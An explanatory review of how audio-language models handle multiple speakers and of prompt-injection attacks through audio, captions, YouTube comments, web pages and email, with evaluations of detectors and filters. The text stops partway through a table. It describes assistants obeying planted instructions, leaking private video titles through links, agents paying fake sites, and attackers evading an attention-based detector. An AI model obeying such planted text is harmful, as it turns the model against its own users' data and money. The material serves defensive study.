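*Still Between Us?* deals with third-party interruptions, in which someone else speaks while a user is talking to an assistant. For example, a user asks whether to order the new pasta, and a companion says to get the usual. A model that attributes both sentences to the user will treat the second as a change of mind.

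The researchers started with recorded requests to voice assistants. A language model wrote interruptions for 26 kinds of situation, such as corrections, useful details and off-topic remarks, and a speech generator voiced them. The researchers counted a response as correct if the model used an interruption that helped with the user's request or ignored one that didn't. On 2,000 test recordings, five models responded correctly only 19% to 24% of the time.

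These scores probably understate the models' ability, because nobody had told them the rule. GPT-4o-audio followed the rule in 21% of trials, yet the language model that judged its answers gave them an average of 4.06 out of 5 for helpfulness.

A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers made recordings in which the user's voice spoke all the words, including the interruption, and compared each model's answers to the two versions. On an overlap scale where 1 is a perfect match, Kimi-Audio scored 0.99 and GPT-4o-audio 0.93, so the change of voice made almost no difference to their answers. The other three models scored between 0.39 and 0.71. Those scores are harder to interpret because a model's answers can vary for reasons unrelated to voice.

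### Instructions and training

The researchers tried the simplest remedy, telling the model about the second speaker, on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model. The prompt said that several people were in the room and correctly told the model, for each recording, whether to take the interruption into account or ignore it. The model still followed the rule in only 37% of trials, up from 24%, and its average helpfulness fell from 3.22 to 3.17.

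The researchers attribute the small gain to the model's habit of ignoring whatever came second, which happened to be correct when the interruption was irrelevant. When the interruption was useful, the model still ran the two speakers' words together. Instructing a model to ignore the second speaker helps little if the model can't identify where that speaker starts.

One small model is weak evidence, but *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in larger ones. The recordings, each about two minutes long, contained a main speaker and a bystander. Each model received a description of the main speaker and an instruction to listen only to that person, so the right answer to any question about the bystander was "I don't know". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer 59% of the time and GPT-4o-audio about 45%. Both models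 are now old. The test was also about privacy, and a model that reveals what a bystander said would not necessarily obey the bystander.

Training worked much better. After further training on 88,000 examples, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B followed the interruption rule in 83% of trials. On 100 recordings of real people, taken from meetings and a sitcom, it improved from 17% to 60%. Zhan and colleagues trained two open models to answer 94% and 96% of the bystander questions correctly, and both still answered more than 92% of questions about the main speaker. The training recordings were made with the same procedure as half of the test recordings, which will have helped the models' scores.

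When the researchers trained the model only on interruptions, it learned to recognise them by their wording. It scored 82% on the interruption test, but it also responded as if someone had interrupted in 86% of the recordings where one person said everything. Adding ordinary requests from single speakers to the training data cut that error rate to 67%. The rate fell to 16% only after the researchers added recordings with an interruption's words in the user's own voice. A model can therefore score well on interruptions while making little use of differences between voices. Such a model might also treat a podcast guest's words as its user's if they were phrased as a request.

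### Hearing the voices and using them

*HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tested 20 models on 887 clips of real meetings, broadcasts and conversations. The clips averaged four speakers and a minute and a half. For some questions, the models had to choose which of five voices had said a sentence. For others, they had to use that knowledge, for example to pick out something else the same person had said.

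For these indirect questions, the researchers also made a second version of each clip, using voice cloning to give one sentence to a different speaker. This changed the right answer but none of the words. A model that ignores voices will answer both versions the same way, so it will get at least one wrong.

| Model | Matched a sentence to its voice | Found another sentence by the same person | Got both versions of the clip right |
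|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 96% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 92% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 60% | 80% | 16% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 26% | 60% | 9% |
| The same Qwen model after training | 80% | 92% | 71% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Most of the open models scored close to chance on the direct questions, so part of their problem is telling voices apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this, but its score fell by half when it had to get both versions right, which suggests that it often relied on what each person was likely to say. The trained model got 71% of the pairs right, so the altered clips were not impossibly hard. Lee and colleagues had rewarded that model for writing a transcript with speaker labels before it answered.

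Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, looked for the failure inside three open models, Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox and SALMONN. In each recording, six people read aloud in turn for five seconds each, and the model had to describe what one of them talked about. The models described what the right person said in 6% to 16% of trials, below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

The scores fall below chance partly because Das counted answers that matched none of the six speakers as wrong. These made up 40% of Ultravox's answers. About 13% of the rest were right, which is still no better than guessing.

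Das then changed how the models distributed their attention across the recording, which many small components called attention heads control. In 100 heads, less than a tenth of each model's total, Das raised the attention weight on the chosen speaker's part of the recording and lowered it on the other five. Without any training, the models then described the chosen speaker in 91% to 99% of trials.

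The models had evidently taken in enough of each speaker's words to describe them, but failed to select the right ones. However, the adjustment also solved a harder problem for the models by marking exactly where the chosen speaker's words began and ended, so the experiment can't show that they would have found those words by recognising a voice.

As further evidence, Das found that attention heads chosen using a written version of the task, with six labelled passages and no sound, steered the audio models correctly in 81% to 95% of trials. The models may follow a speaker through a recording much as they follow a numbered passage in a document. That would fit Billa's finding that some audio-language models form an internal transcript, which would not show who was speaking unless it had labels.

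The low starting scores warrant caution. Das describes the request as "one neutral prompt", and if its wording didn't clearly identify a speaker, that would partly explain the scores. The models also ran at reduced numerical precision, which can distort this kind of analysis, and most of the sixth speaker's passage fell outside the 30 seconds that the encoders process.

### Speech meant for someone else

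People near a voice assistant often say things that aren't meant for it. In *DUPLEXACT*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time, handle such speech. In 200 generated recordings, a third person said something unrelated in the background while the user was talking. In another 200, the user turned aside to speak to someone else, for example interrupting a question about sofas to ask a friend to hold a water bottle.

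The researchers first checked whether the model stayed silent during the overheard words, apart from a brief "mhm". If it did, a language model judged whether the tested model's later reply avoided repeating those words, answering them or treating them as a fact or a task. The last column of the table multiplies the two pass rates to give the share of all trials that passed both tests.

| Model | Stayed silent | Kept the words out of its later reply, if it had stayed silent | Both |
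|---|---|---|---|
| *Closed models* | | | |
| Grok Voice | 98.5% | 75.4% | 74% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 93.5% | 73.8% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 79.0% | 81.3% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 68.5% | 79.9% | 55% |
| *Open models* | | | |
| Voila-Autonomous | 99.0% | 82.6% | 82% |
| Lychee-FD | 80.8% | 97.5% | 79% |
| FLM-Audio | 84.2% | 87.5% | 74% |
| BayLing-Duplex | 78.0% | 91.3% | 71% |
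| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 72.8% | 83.8% | 61% |
| VITA-1.5 | 55.5% | 91.4% | 51% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 47.0% | 79.8% | 38% |
| Moshi | 32.5% | 89.2% | 29% |
| Freeze-Omni | 61.5% | 9.8% | 6% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 11.8% | 2.1% | 0% |

Freeze-Omni's results show why the second score is needed. The model stayed silent in most trials, but the overheard words then appeared in about nine out of ten of its later replies. For an agent with tools, this delayed effect is more dangerous than an immediate reply, because a user who hears no reaction will assume the agent ignored the remark.

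A model can score well at ignoring overheard speech because it makes little use of any speech. Voila-Autonomous has the best combined score, but in a separate test of turn-taking, only 20% of its well-timed replies addressed what the user wanted. The figure for the closed models was 79% to 83%, so their scores for ignoring speech are more informative.

Those four models kept a third person's background speech out of about 95% to 100% of their later replies, but kept the user's remarks to someone else out of only 43% to 61%. If failing to stay silent also counts as an error, the models handled between a fifth and a half of the user's asides correctly.

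The background voice was different from the user's, and Dong and colleagues had also made it much quieter and more muffled. The models may have relied on any of these differences. A podcast guest speaks clearly into a good microphone, so the high scores for background speech are a poor guide to how a model would treat a guest's words. The scores for asides also don't show how often a model would act on such a remark, since a model failed even if it only mentioned the water bottle in passing.

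A recording can change a model's answer even when the answer repeats none of its words. In *Selective Listening*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models written multiple-choice questions together with irrelevant recordings. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B changed its answer to 11% of science questions when the recording was speech and to 9% when it was environmental sound. Because the two figures are so close, the speech probably acted mostly as a distraction and wasn't mistaken for part of the question. The researchers reduced the effect by turning down the audio signal inside the model whenever the written request didn't require sound. This wouldn't help when a model is asked to summarize a podcast, because that request requires the audio.

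### Whose words count

A model that knows who said what must still decide whose words to act on. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with 1,152 short scenes in English and Mandarin. In some scenes, one person asks the assistant to do something that only another person may approve, and that other person has agreed, refused or not yet decided. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 76% of these scenes correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash handled 79%. The best score across all the English scenes was 67%.

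The weaker open models failed mainly because they couldn't follow the audio. But the strongest models still made mistakes when Xiong and colleagues gave them clean transcripts, so better audio comprehension alone would not be enough. Models also spoke when nobody had addressed them. In scenes cut off while people were still talking among themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded 22% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 48%.

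Such errors can carry over into actions. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents that served groups of simulated people with different permissions. The agent had to name the person behind each tool call, and the tools didn't check the voice. An agent could therefore reach the right result through a call in the wrong person's name, or one that the person had no right to request. A user who checked only the outcome would miss the error. Even when such calls weren't counted as failures, the best agent met everyone's goals and kept to the privacy rules in only 65% of the sessions with tools. The more capable agents did worse when the group was larger.

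Even if an agent could identify every speaker perfectly, it would still need to work out whether the words were meant for it. Suppose a lecturer plays last week's lecture to an agent and asks for a summary. The recording is in the user's own voice, but "email me your essays by Friday" was meant for the students. An agent that treated every sentence in its user's voice as addressed to it would take this as a request. The closed models' trouble with asides is a small version of the same problem, because the asides were also in the user's voice but not meant for the model.

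*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise distinguishes recognising a voice from establishing that the speaker may give a particular instruction. Defences that compare voices are also vulnerable to attackers who clone one. According to *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks, few defences yet connect the source of a sound, the person it was meant for, the speaker's authority and the permission to act.

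When a user uploads a podcast and types a request, the agent can follow a simpler rule and ignore instructions from any voice in the recording. It then doesn't need to recognise who is speaking, but its model must keep to the rule. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, GPT-4o-audio nearly always answered the question in the recording instead of the one the user had typed.

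## Reports from products in use

In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a YouTube video to redirect ChatGPT, which had just gained plugins, add-ons that let it use outside services. One plugin, VoxScript, fetched the transcripts of YouTube videos. Rehberger added instructions to the end of the transcript of one of his own videos. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, ChatGPT was supposed to print a line announcing that the injection had worked and then tell jokes as a genie. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* reports that when he asked for a summary of the video, the model, GPT-4, followed the added instructions.

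The lawyer Ralph Losey doubted this and, a few days later, asked for a summary of the same video through the same plugin. Losey (2023), in *Testing a Red Team’s Claim of a Successful “Injection Attack” of ChatGPT-4*, reports that the genie introduced itself after the summary and told the same joke every time, but the announcement never appeared. He doesn't say how many times he tried, but his check is useful because he had no stake in the claim and got most of the same result on an ordinary account. He thought someone had fixed the weakness soon afterwards.

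Rehberger changed only the video's captions, which the plugin fetched as text. He didn't need to alter the sound, and in the video he never claims to be a genie or tells a joke. The attack used the transcript route without a speech recogniser, so the video's owner could write whatever the language model would read.

In a short post with the same title as Rehberger's, Willison called this the first attack on a ChatGPT plugin he had seen "in the wild", meaning that it worked on a product people were using. The instructions were harmless, and Rehberger had planted them in his own video.

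Rehberger also tried the video on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard didn't follow the instructions in the video, but it couldn't load the transcript and made things up instead, so the result isn't evidence that it was secure.

### What has changed since 2023

Some products still rely on captions. The technology site Android Authority describes a Gemini feature that answers questions about a YouTube video by adding the video's closed captions to the user's prompt. Software generates the captions for most videos, but creators can supply their own, so the prompt may include text written by someone the user doesn't know.

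Other products also process a video's images. In 2024 Rehberger found that instructions shown in a video's frames could make Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out Gemini models, send a user's data to an outsider. The site sent the data in its requests for images from an outside address. Embrace the Red reports that Google fixed the weakness.

In Google's newer mode, the model chooses among frames, audio and transcript. Doshi and Lučić say that developers can already use this mode on YouTube videos. It works with three of the Gemini Flash models, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google To Bring New Video Understanding Tech To Ask YouTube*. An attacker can't count on such a model using any one channel, but could put the same instructions in several.

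Developers have also trained models to resist planted instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) described Gemini 2.5 as its most secure model family yet, and gave the example of an agent that encounters hidden instructions in an email while summarising an inbox. Rehberger's result with GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would obey instructions in a caption.

PC Gamer's *One YouTuber has been poisoning AI tools that access her videos* reports that the YouTuber f4mi planted text in her subtitle files to spoil them for AI tools that were copying subtitles to produce imitation videos. She wasn't trying to take over anyone's agent, but her case shows that at least one person outside research has written captions for machines rather than viewers.

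### Comments that steered YouTube's assistant

YouTube gives creators an assistant, Ask Studio, on the site where they manage their channels. When a creator asks what viewers are saying, the assistant reads and summarises the comments. In May 2026, a researcher writing as javoriuski reported that a comment could steer the assistant.

javoriuski (2026), in *Leaking YouTube Creators Private Videos*, describes two versions of the attack. In the first, a comment posed as a message from YouTube's staff and asked the assistant to put an official-looking notice at the top of its summary. After a few attempts with different comments, one worked. The creator would have had no sign that the notice came from a stranger. Nor did the creator have to think of asking about comments, because YouTube's own suggested prompts fed them to the assistant at a click.

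javoriuski reported this to Google. By javoriuski's account, Google replied that the attack required "social engineering", meaning that it depended on tricking a person, and that it was not a security bug.

In the second, more serious version, the comment asked the assistant to add a link that included the title of one of the channel's videos. When the creator clicked the link, the title went to javoriuski's server. The assistant could see private videos, so the title could reveal a project the creator hadn't announced. Google's *Learn about Ask Studio in YouTube Studio* confirms that creators can select draft, private or unlisted videos for the assistant to comment on. Google again said this was not a bug.

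Google's description partly fits the second version, in which nothing leaks until a person clicks, but it fits the first version badly. javoriuski argues that the attacker never had to win the creator's trust, because the creator already trusted Google's assistant, which presented the attacker's text as its own. This seems to be an accurate account of what happened. In OpenAI's terms, the comment was the source of the attack and the link was the sink. Google had built an assistant with access to both, as well as to private data.

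This account comes from one researcher, who gives no success rate and reports no fix. It is also the only account of Google's replies. Ask Studio was still running in late November 2026, when *YouTube enables simultaneous queries in Ask Studio* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that users could now start a new query while the assistant worked on another.

Comments are text attached to a video, so neither version shows that an instruction in the soundtrack would have worked. The case is still relevant to attacks through sound, which need a language model to obey the false words once they are in the transcript. The studies of older speech recognisers got false words into a transcript but did not test that step. Here, three years after Rehberger's demonstration, a commercial assistant obeyed a sentence in material that its user had only asked it to summarise. The attacker also did not need to publish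 a recording, as a podcaster would, since anyone can comment on a stranger's video.

### Broadcasts that set off smart speakers

Sound has also triggered actions by products, though in plain speech that everyone nearby could hear. In January 2017, a San Diego television station ran a story about a six-year-old who had ordered a dollhouse and cookies through Alexa, Amazon's assistant. When the presenter repeated the story on air, it accidentally made several viewers' Echo speakers begin ordering the same things, according to PhoneArena's *Burger King ad tries to get your Google Home to list*.

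Three months later, Burger King deliberately triggered Google's voice assistant with a TV ad. Kell (2017), in *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*, describes an actor who says that 15 seconds is too short to explain the Whopper's ingredients, then says the assistant's wake phrase and asks what the burger is. The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home* reports that phones and speakers around the country answered by reading from Wikipedia, and calls the ad probably the first to trigger such devices intentionally.

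The advertising agency said in its 2017 Cannes Lions award entry that the campaign triggered thousands of devices. The agency was competing for a prize and had a reason to make its campaign look big, so the number is only a rough guide. But a national broadcast could easily reach that many speakers, because people kept them near their televisions, which is why the agency chose the idea.

Google reacted to Burger King's TV advertisement within three hours, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Burger King Spams Google Home With New TV Commercial* (2017). Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reports that Google's speakers stopped answering the advertisement but still answered the same question from a person. Google had probably set its system to recognise that recording. Such a block works only once the company knows about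 the recording.

Meanwhile, pranksters edited the Wikipedia entry. IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices* lists "toenails" and "cyanide" among the ingredients they added. The advertisement sent the speakers to a page that anyone could change, so Burger King did not control the answer. An agent that follows a spoken instruction to open a web page is similarly exposed to whoever controls the page.

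The incident did little more than annoy viewers. Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, judged it outrageous but not illegal.

These broadcasts are good evidence that one recording can deliver the same command to many devices, but weak evidence about agents that summarise media. The smart speakers treated whatever followed the wake phrase as a command, while an agent summarising a programme receives the words as part of the programme. The commands also weren't hidden, which is why Google and the press heard about the advertisement on the day it aired.

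### How companies responded to AudioHijack

Nobody has reported any use of AudioHijack, the attack that made hosted models misuse their tools, outside research. Chen and colleagues told Microsoft and Mistral about the attack before publishing their work, according to the security news site CyberInsider.

Christian's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* quotes a statement Microsoft sent to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft thanked the researchers and said that they had tested the model through "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that, in practice, developers often build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding further protection. Mistral did not respond to the magazine.

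Microsoft is right that the researchers tested models and not a finished assistant. But in its statement, the company does not dispute the results or announce any change to the model. It leaves protection to each developer who pays for access, and some will not add any.

Press coverage described the attack in more everyday settings than the experiments tested. Christian calls the sounds "completely undetectable to the human ear" and imagines a video hijacking a smart speaker while playing in the background. Chen and colleagues report neither a listening test nor playback through a loudspeaker. Christian does mention that the attackers needed the model's weights. He also quotes lead researcher Meng Chen, who told IEEE Spectrum that preparing a signal takes half an hour.

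The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also has an entry on AudioHijack in its public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, titled *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026). The entry describes a research demonstration, so counting such entries as attacks would overstate how many have happened.

### Planted text on web pages and in email

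More is known about attacks in text, because security teams have found instructions that real attackers planted. In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which reports a search for prompt injections on the public web. Google's researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, for phrases common in prompt injections. They had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand. Most of the phrase matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the phrase search alone would have been misleading.

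Many of the genuine cases were pranks, such as hidden instructions for AI agents to change their tone. Some site owners wanted agents to recommend their business or stay off their site, and others wanted summaries to include useful context. Google found a few attempts to steal data and some sites with commands to delete the files on a user's computer. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and that most of the people behind these pages were experimenting.

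Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media.

More organised attempts followed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented in July. One site posed as software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative site. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search results so that agents would find them.

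Zscaler then tested its own agent on the sites, running it with 26 language models. With four of them, the agent made the payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference to the real one. These tests took place in a closed environment, and the report identifies no real user whose agent paid.

In October the email security company Barracuda described phishing emails that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The visible part tried to make the recipient open a dangerous attachment, while hidden text was meant to make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. In another example, an invoice contained a hidden request for the assistant to list a change of payment details as a priority. Barracuda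 did not say how widespread the campaign was.

These reports show that attackers are trying to influence agents with text. They provide less evidence about how often the attempts succeed against real users.

### Looking for malicious use of hidden audio

There is no comparable record for sound, even of attempts. A news search in early December 2026 found research demonstrations and attacks that used text, but no confirmed case of anyone maliciously using hidden audio against an AI agent. The search did not cover companies' private records, and the only incident database entry it included was the OECD's on AudioHijack.

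The absence of reports is weak evidence that there have been no attacks, because few people are able to notice one. A user who never listens to a podcast won't hear anything odd in it. If the agent sends an email the user didn't ask for, the user may find it later, but would still have to connect it with an episode the agent summarised last week. They might just as easily assume the model made a mistake.

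The company that runs the agent could have the recording and a log of the agent's actions. But an unwanted email can look the same in the log as one the user requested, so the company would have to examine the recording to find out why the agent sent it. A podcast host or video platform has the recording but usually doesn't know what an agent did after processing it.

Outside researchers could copy Google's method by transcribing millions of podcasts and searching the text for instructions to AI agents. This would find plainly spoken instructions, including ones that failed. It would probably miss perturbations aimed at an audio-language model, because these need not produce any words in another system's transcript. Unlike a planted sentence on a web page, which stays readable even if it doesn't work, a failed perturbation may leave only a slight echo in the podcast.

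The security companies' findings depend on where they looked. Google searched the text of web pages, Zscaler studied websites and Barracuda studied emails. None of the three searches covered soundtracks.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on detection. Suppose there have been *n* attacks, and each has an independent chance *d* that someone discovers it and makes it public. The chance of hearing about none of them is

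P(no report) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If *d* were 5%, the chance that all the attacks stayed unknown would be about 60% for ten attacks and less than 1% for a hundred. If *d* were 0.1%, it would be about 90% even for a hundred. Nobody has measured *d* for hidden audio. For the Burger King advertisement it was practically 100%, since the advertisement worked by being heard. The lack of reports is therefore much stronger evidence against many crude, audible attacks than against a few careful ones.

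Attackers may also have had little reason to use sound. Google expects them to weigh effort against benefit, and text is easier to use in nearly every respect. Making an audio perturbation requires the weights of the target model or a closely related one, and compression may ruin it. Editing captions or leaving a comment takes no acoustic skill, and both have worked against commercial products.

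## Tests of detectors and audio filters

A company that runs an agent can check a recording, or the agent's answer, before the agent acts. A detector flags anything that shows signs of an attack. A filter changes the sound of every recording to try to destroy any hidden instruction. Detectors miss some attacks and flag some harmless recordings, while filters can make ordinary speech harder to understand.

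### Five defences against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues tested five defences against their own attack. They adapted most of the defences from work on text or on speech recognisers, because nobody had built one for this threat.

The simplest defence was a warning in the prompt. It explained what a planted instruction is, gave examples of a normal answer and a hijacked one, and told the model to ignore anything injected. The researchers tested it on Voxtral-Mini with recordings made to attack the model without the warning. The attack success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, but by more for phishing links and refusals of harmless requests. The small effect makes sense because the attack draws the model's attention away from its written instructions, which include the warning. Earlier tests of warnings against plain spoken instructions had mixed results.

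The second defence showed the model the user's request and its own reply, and asked whether the reply followed a planted instruction. This caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. It almost never caught needless refusals or false claims that the model couldn't hear the audio, since both look like ordinary answers. It did better when the reply was openly malicious, so 28% may understate how often it would catch an email that the user never asked for.

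The other three defences look for signs of an attack in how the model processes the recording. One hides part of the audio from the model and measures how much its predictions change:

D = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)

Here *p* is the model's probabilities for the next token when it has the whole recording, and *q* is its probabilities when part of the audio is masked. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If masking doesn't change the probabilities, D is zero. Perturbations tend to be fragile, so the researchers expected altered recordings to react to masking differently from normal ones.

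Masking detected attacks, but not reliably. It scored between 0.71 and 0.85 on area under the curve, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless recording. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With the alarm threshold set to make the two error rates equal, masking missed 21% to 36% of the attacks and flagged the same share of harmless recordings. It worked better when it hid less of the audio.

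The fourth defence was adapted from WaveGuard, a detector for speech recognisers that slightly distorts a recording and checks whether the transcript changes. Ordinary speech should produce nearly the same transcript, while a false sentence produced by a perturbation tends to change substantially. An audio-language model may answer without writing a transcript, so Chen and colleagues compared its predictions instead. They tried four distortions, including filtering and resampling, and all scored below 0.6, not much better than guessing.

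#### Inspecting the model's attention

The most successful detector used the attack's own mechanism against it. While the model writes a reply, its attention is divided between the recording and the user's request. The detector measures this division in every part of the model and subtracts one from the other:

difference = attention to the recording − attention to the request

Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the patterns of hijacked replies from those of normal ones. It flagged 93% of the attacks (a recall of 0.93), and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks (a precision of 0.98).

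They then tested an attacker who anticipated the detector. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, meaning it missed about three in ten attacks. Trying to evade detection reduced the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

This detector needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that hosts a model could run it, but a developer who only sends requests to someone else's model could not. The classifier learned from examples of only one attack, and a spoken command might produce a different pattern. The published tests don't cover spoken commands.

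### When malicious recordings are rare

Suppose an agent processes 10,000 clips, of which 10 are malicious. The self-check would catch about 3 of the 10 (28%) and flag about 400 of the 9,990 harmless clips (4%), so about one in 140 flagged clips would be malicious.

The attention detector's 98% precision seems to rule out such a result, but precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. Chen and colleagues don't give the proportion of attacks in theirs. If half the recordings were attacks, the false alarm rate *f* follows from the precision *p* and the recall *r*:

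f = r × (1 − p) / p = 0.93 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.019

Among the 10,000 clips, the detector would then catch about 9 of the 10 attacks and raise about 190 false alarms. Its precision would be about 5%, even though the detector hadn't changed.

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 9,990 | Flags that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 3 | 400 | 1 in 140 |
| Masking, best result | 8 | 2,100 | 1 in 270 |
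| Attention | 9 | 190 | 1 in 21 |
| Attention, when the attacker anticipates it | 7 | 770 | 1 in 110 |

The two attention rows assume a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless clips, and the masking row uses the threshold at which the two error rates are equal. The rate of one malicious clip in a thousand is also an assumption, and probably too high for podcasts today. At one in 100,000, the attention detector would raise about 2,000 false alarms for each attack it caught.

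How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens when a clip is flagged. Blocking 190 harmless clips would annoy a lot of people, but asking the user to confirm an unusual action would be much less disruptive. A human reviewer could play all the flagged clips in about 50 minutes, at 15 seconds each, but might hear only a slight echo in the malicious ones.

If the self-check and the attention detector made unrelated mistakes, acting only when both raised a flag would reduce the false alarms to about 8. But the pair would catch only 2 or 3 of the 10 attacks, because the self-check misses so many.

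### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues built CADV to defend against commands that overlap with a user's speech, the kind of attack they studied in *Piggybacking on Perception*. CADV examines the sound before it reaches the agent's model.

A neural network first splits the recording into two tracks and treats the dominant one as the user. If the second track is close to silent, CADV lets the recording through. Otherwise, another network describes each voice as a list of numbers, and CADV measures how similar the lists are. The similarity it requires depends on how loud the second track is, because faint voices are harder to identify. Finally, a speech recogniser transcribes the second track to see whether it contains more than laughter or a stray interjection. CADV blocks the recording only if all three conditions are true:

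block = (the second track is loud enough) and (the voices differ) and (the second voice says something meaningful)

It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, which is useful for a device that several people share. The last check is fairly crude, though, because it looks for meaningful words rather than commands, so a colleague's remark about lunch could pass as easily as an order to transfer money.

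| How the command was disguised | Success without CADV | Success with CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated ultrasound | 82% | 34% |
| Pulsed sound | 76% | 25% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| Very high frequency | 71% | 2% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Noise-like texture | 49% | 6% |
| Very fast speech | 42% | 20% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 33% | 2% |
| Inverted frequencies | 8% | 1% |
| Whisper | 6% | 1% |

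On average, CADV cut the attack success rate from 49% to 14%. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, two defences that only added text to the prompt also reduced it, but by less than CADV did.

Liu and colleagues report detection rates above 80% for several disguises, and say that CADV does especially well on the two inaudible ones. If CADV had blocked more than 80% of the simulated ultrasound attacks, fewer than 20% could have succeeded, but the published figure is 34%. The two measurements may come from different samples. The attack success rates are safer to rely on because they measure what the agents did.

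To measure false alarms, Liu and colleagues added background sound from real places to harmless requests, with 200 requests for each place. CADV wrongly blocked none in a station, one in street traffic, two on a bus and three in a park. With only 200 trials, the true rate in the station could still be up to about 1.5%. CADV blocked 28 requests (14%) in a cafeteria and 70 (35%) in a meeting room with several people talking. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases, but acknowledge that this also makes the assistant less convenient.

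An attacker could get past the voice comparison by replaying or cloning the user's voice. The researchers list both attacks as limitations of the method and leave testing them to future work.

#### Voices in a podcast

CADV depends on the dominant voice being the user's, which makes it a poor fit for podcasts. When someone uploads an interview and types a request, no voice in the recording belongs to the user. CADV would treat the dominant speaker as the user and the other as a possible intruder. If the guest talked over the host, CADV would detect two different voices and meaningful speech from the guest, and would block a normal interview. The 35% false alarm rate in the meeting room gives a rough idea of how often this might happen, and the rate could be higher for a lively panel discussion.

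CADV could also miss the attack. If a host records alone and reads out an instruction, there is no second voice to compare with the host's. An AudioHijack recording may not contain a second voice either, because AudioHijack alters the sound of the recording without adding speech. These are inferences from CADV's design, since Liu and colleagues tested it on short requests with overlapping commands, not on podcasts.

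A company could keep the transcription step and search the whole recording for sentences addressed to an AI system, whoever speaks them. This would also be difficult with podcasts, because hosts constantly tell people to subscribe, visit a website or use a discount code, and an episode about prompt injection might include an example. Google had the same problem when it searched web pages.

CADV makes more sense when a person is talking to a phone in a fairly quiet place. The dominant voice is then probably the user's, and a second voice giving instructions is unusual enough to justify asking about it.

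### Cleaning the recording

A filter processes every recording without classifying it as malicious or harmless, so it avoids false alarms. But any loss of quality also affects all the harmless recordings.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested three simple filters (resampling, noise reduction and compression) on a noise that made Qwen2-Audio write a wake phrase. The original file still worked every time after they changed the sampling rate by a fifth, but larger changes stopped it. It worked 70% of the time after noise reduction at full strength, and weaker settings had no effect. A version that a phone had recorded from a loudspeaker stopped working after full-strength noise reduction or any change to the sampling rate. Re-encoding with the neural codec EnCodec was the most effective filter against both versions.

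These results come from a single target phrase, with ten sampled answers for each setting, and the researchers didn't measure how much the filters harmed ordinary speech. They warned that an attacker who knew about a filter could prepare for it. A year later, Roh and colleagues confirmed this for ordinary compression: their prepared recordings succeeded 85.5% of the time on average after Opus compression at moderate settings, across three models and three kinds of task. They suggested trying codecs with a different design, or changing each incoming recording at random, but tested neither.

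#### Re-encoding before a speech recogniser

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, measured how much re-encoding helps on the transcript route and how far that depends on the attacker. They perturbed 1,000 speech recordings, passed them through different codecs and transcribed them with a small version of Whisper and another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words as a share of the words spoken.

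| Treatment of the perturbed recording | Word errors, Whisper | Word errors, wav2vec 2.0 |
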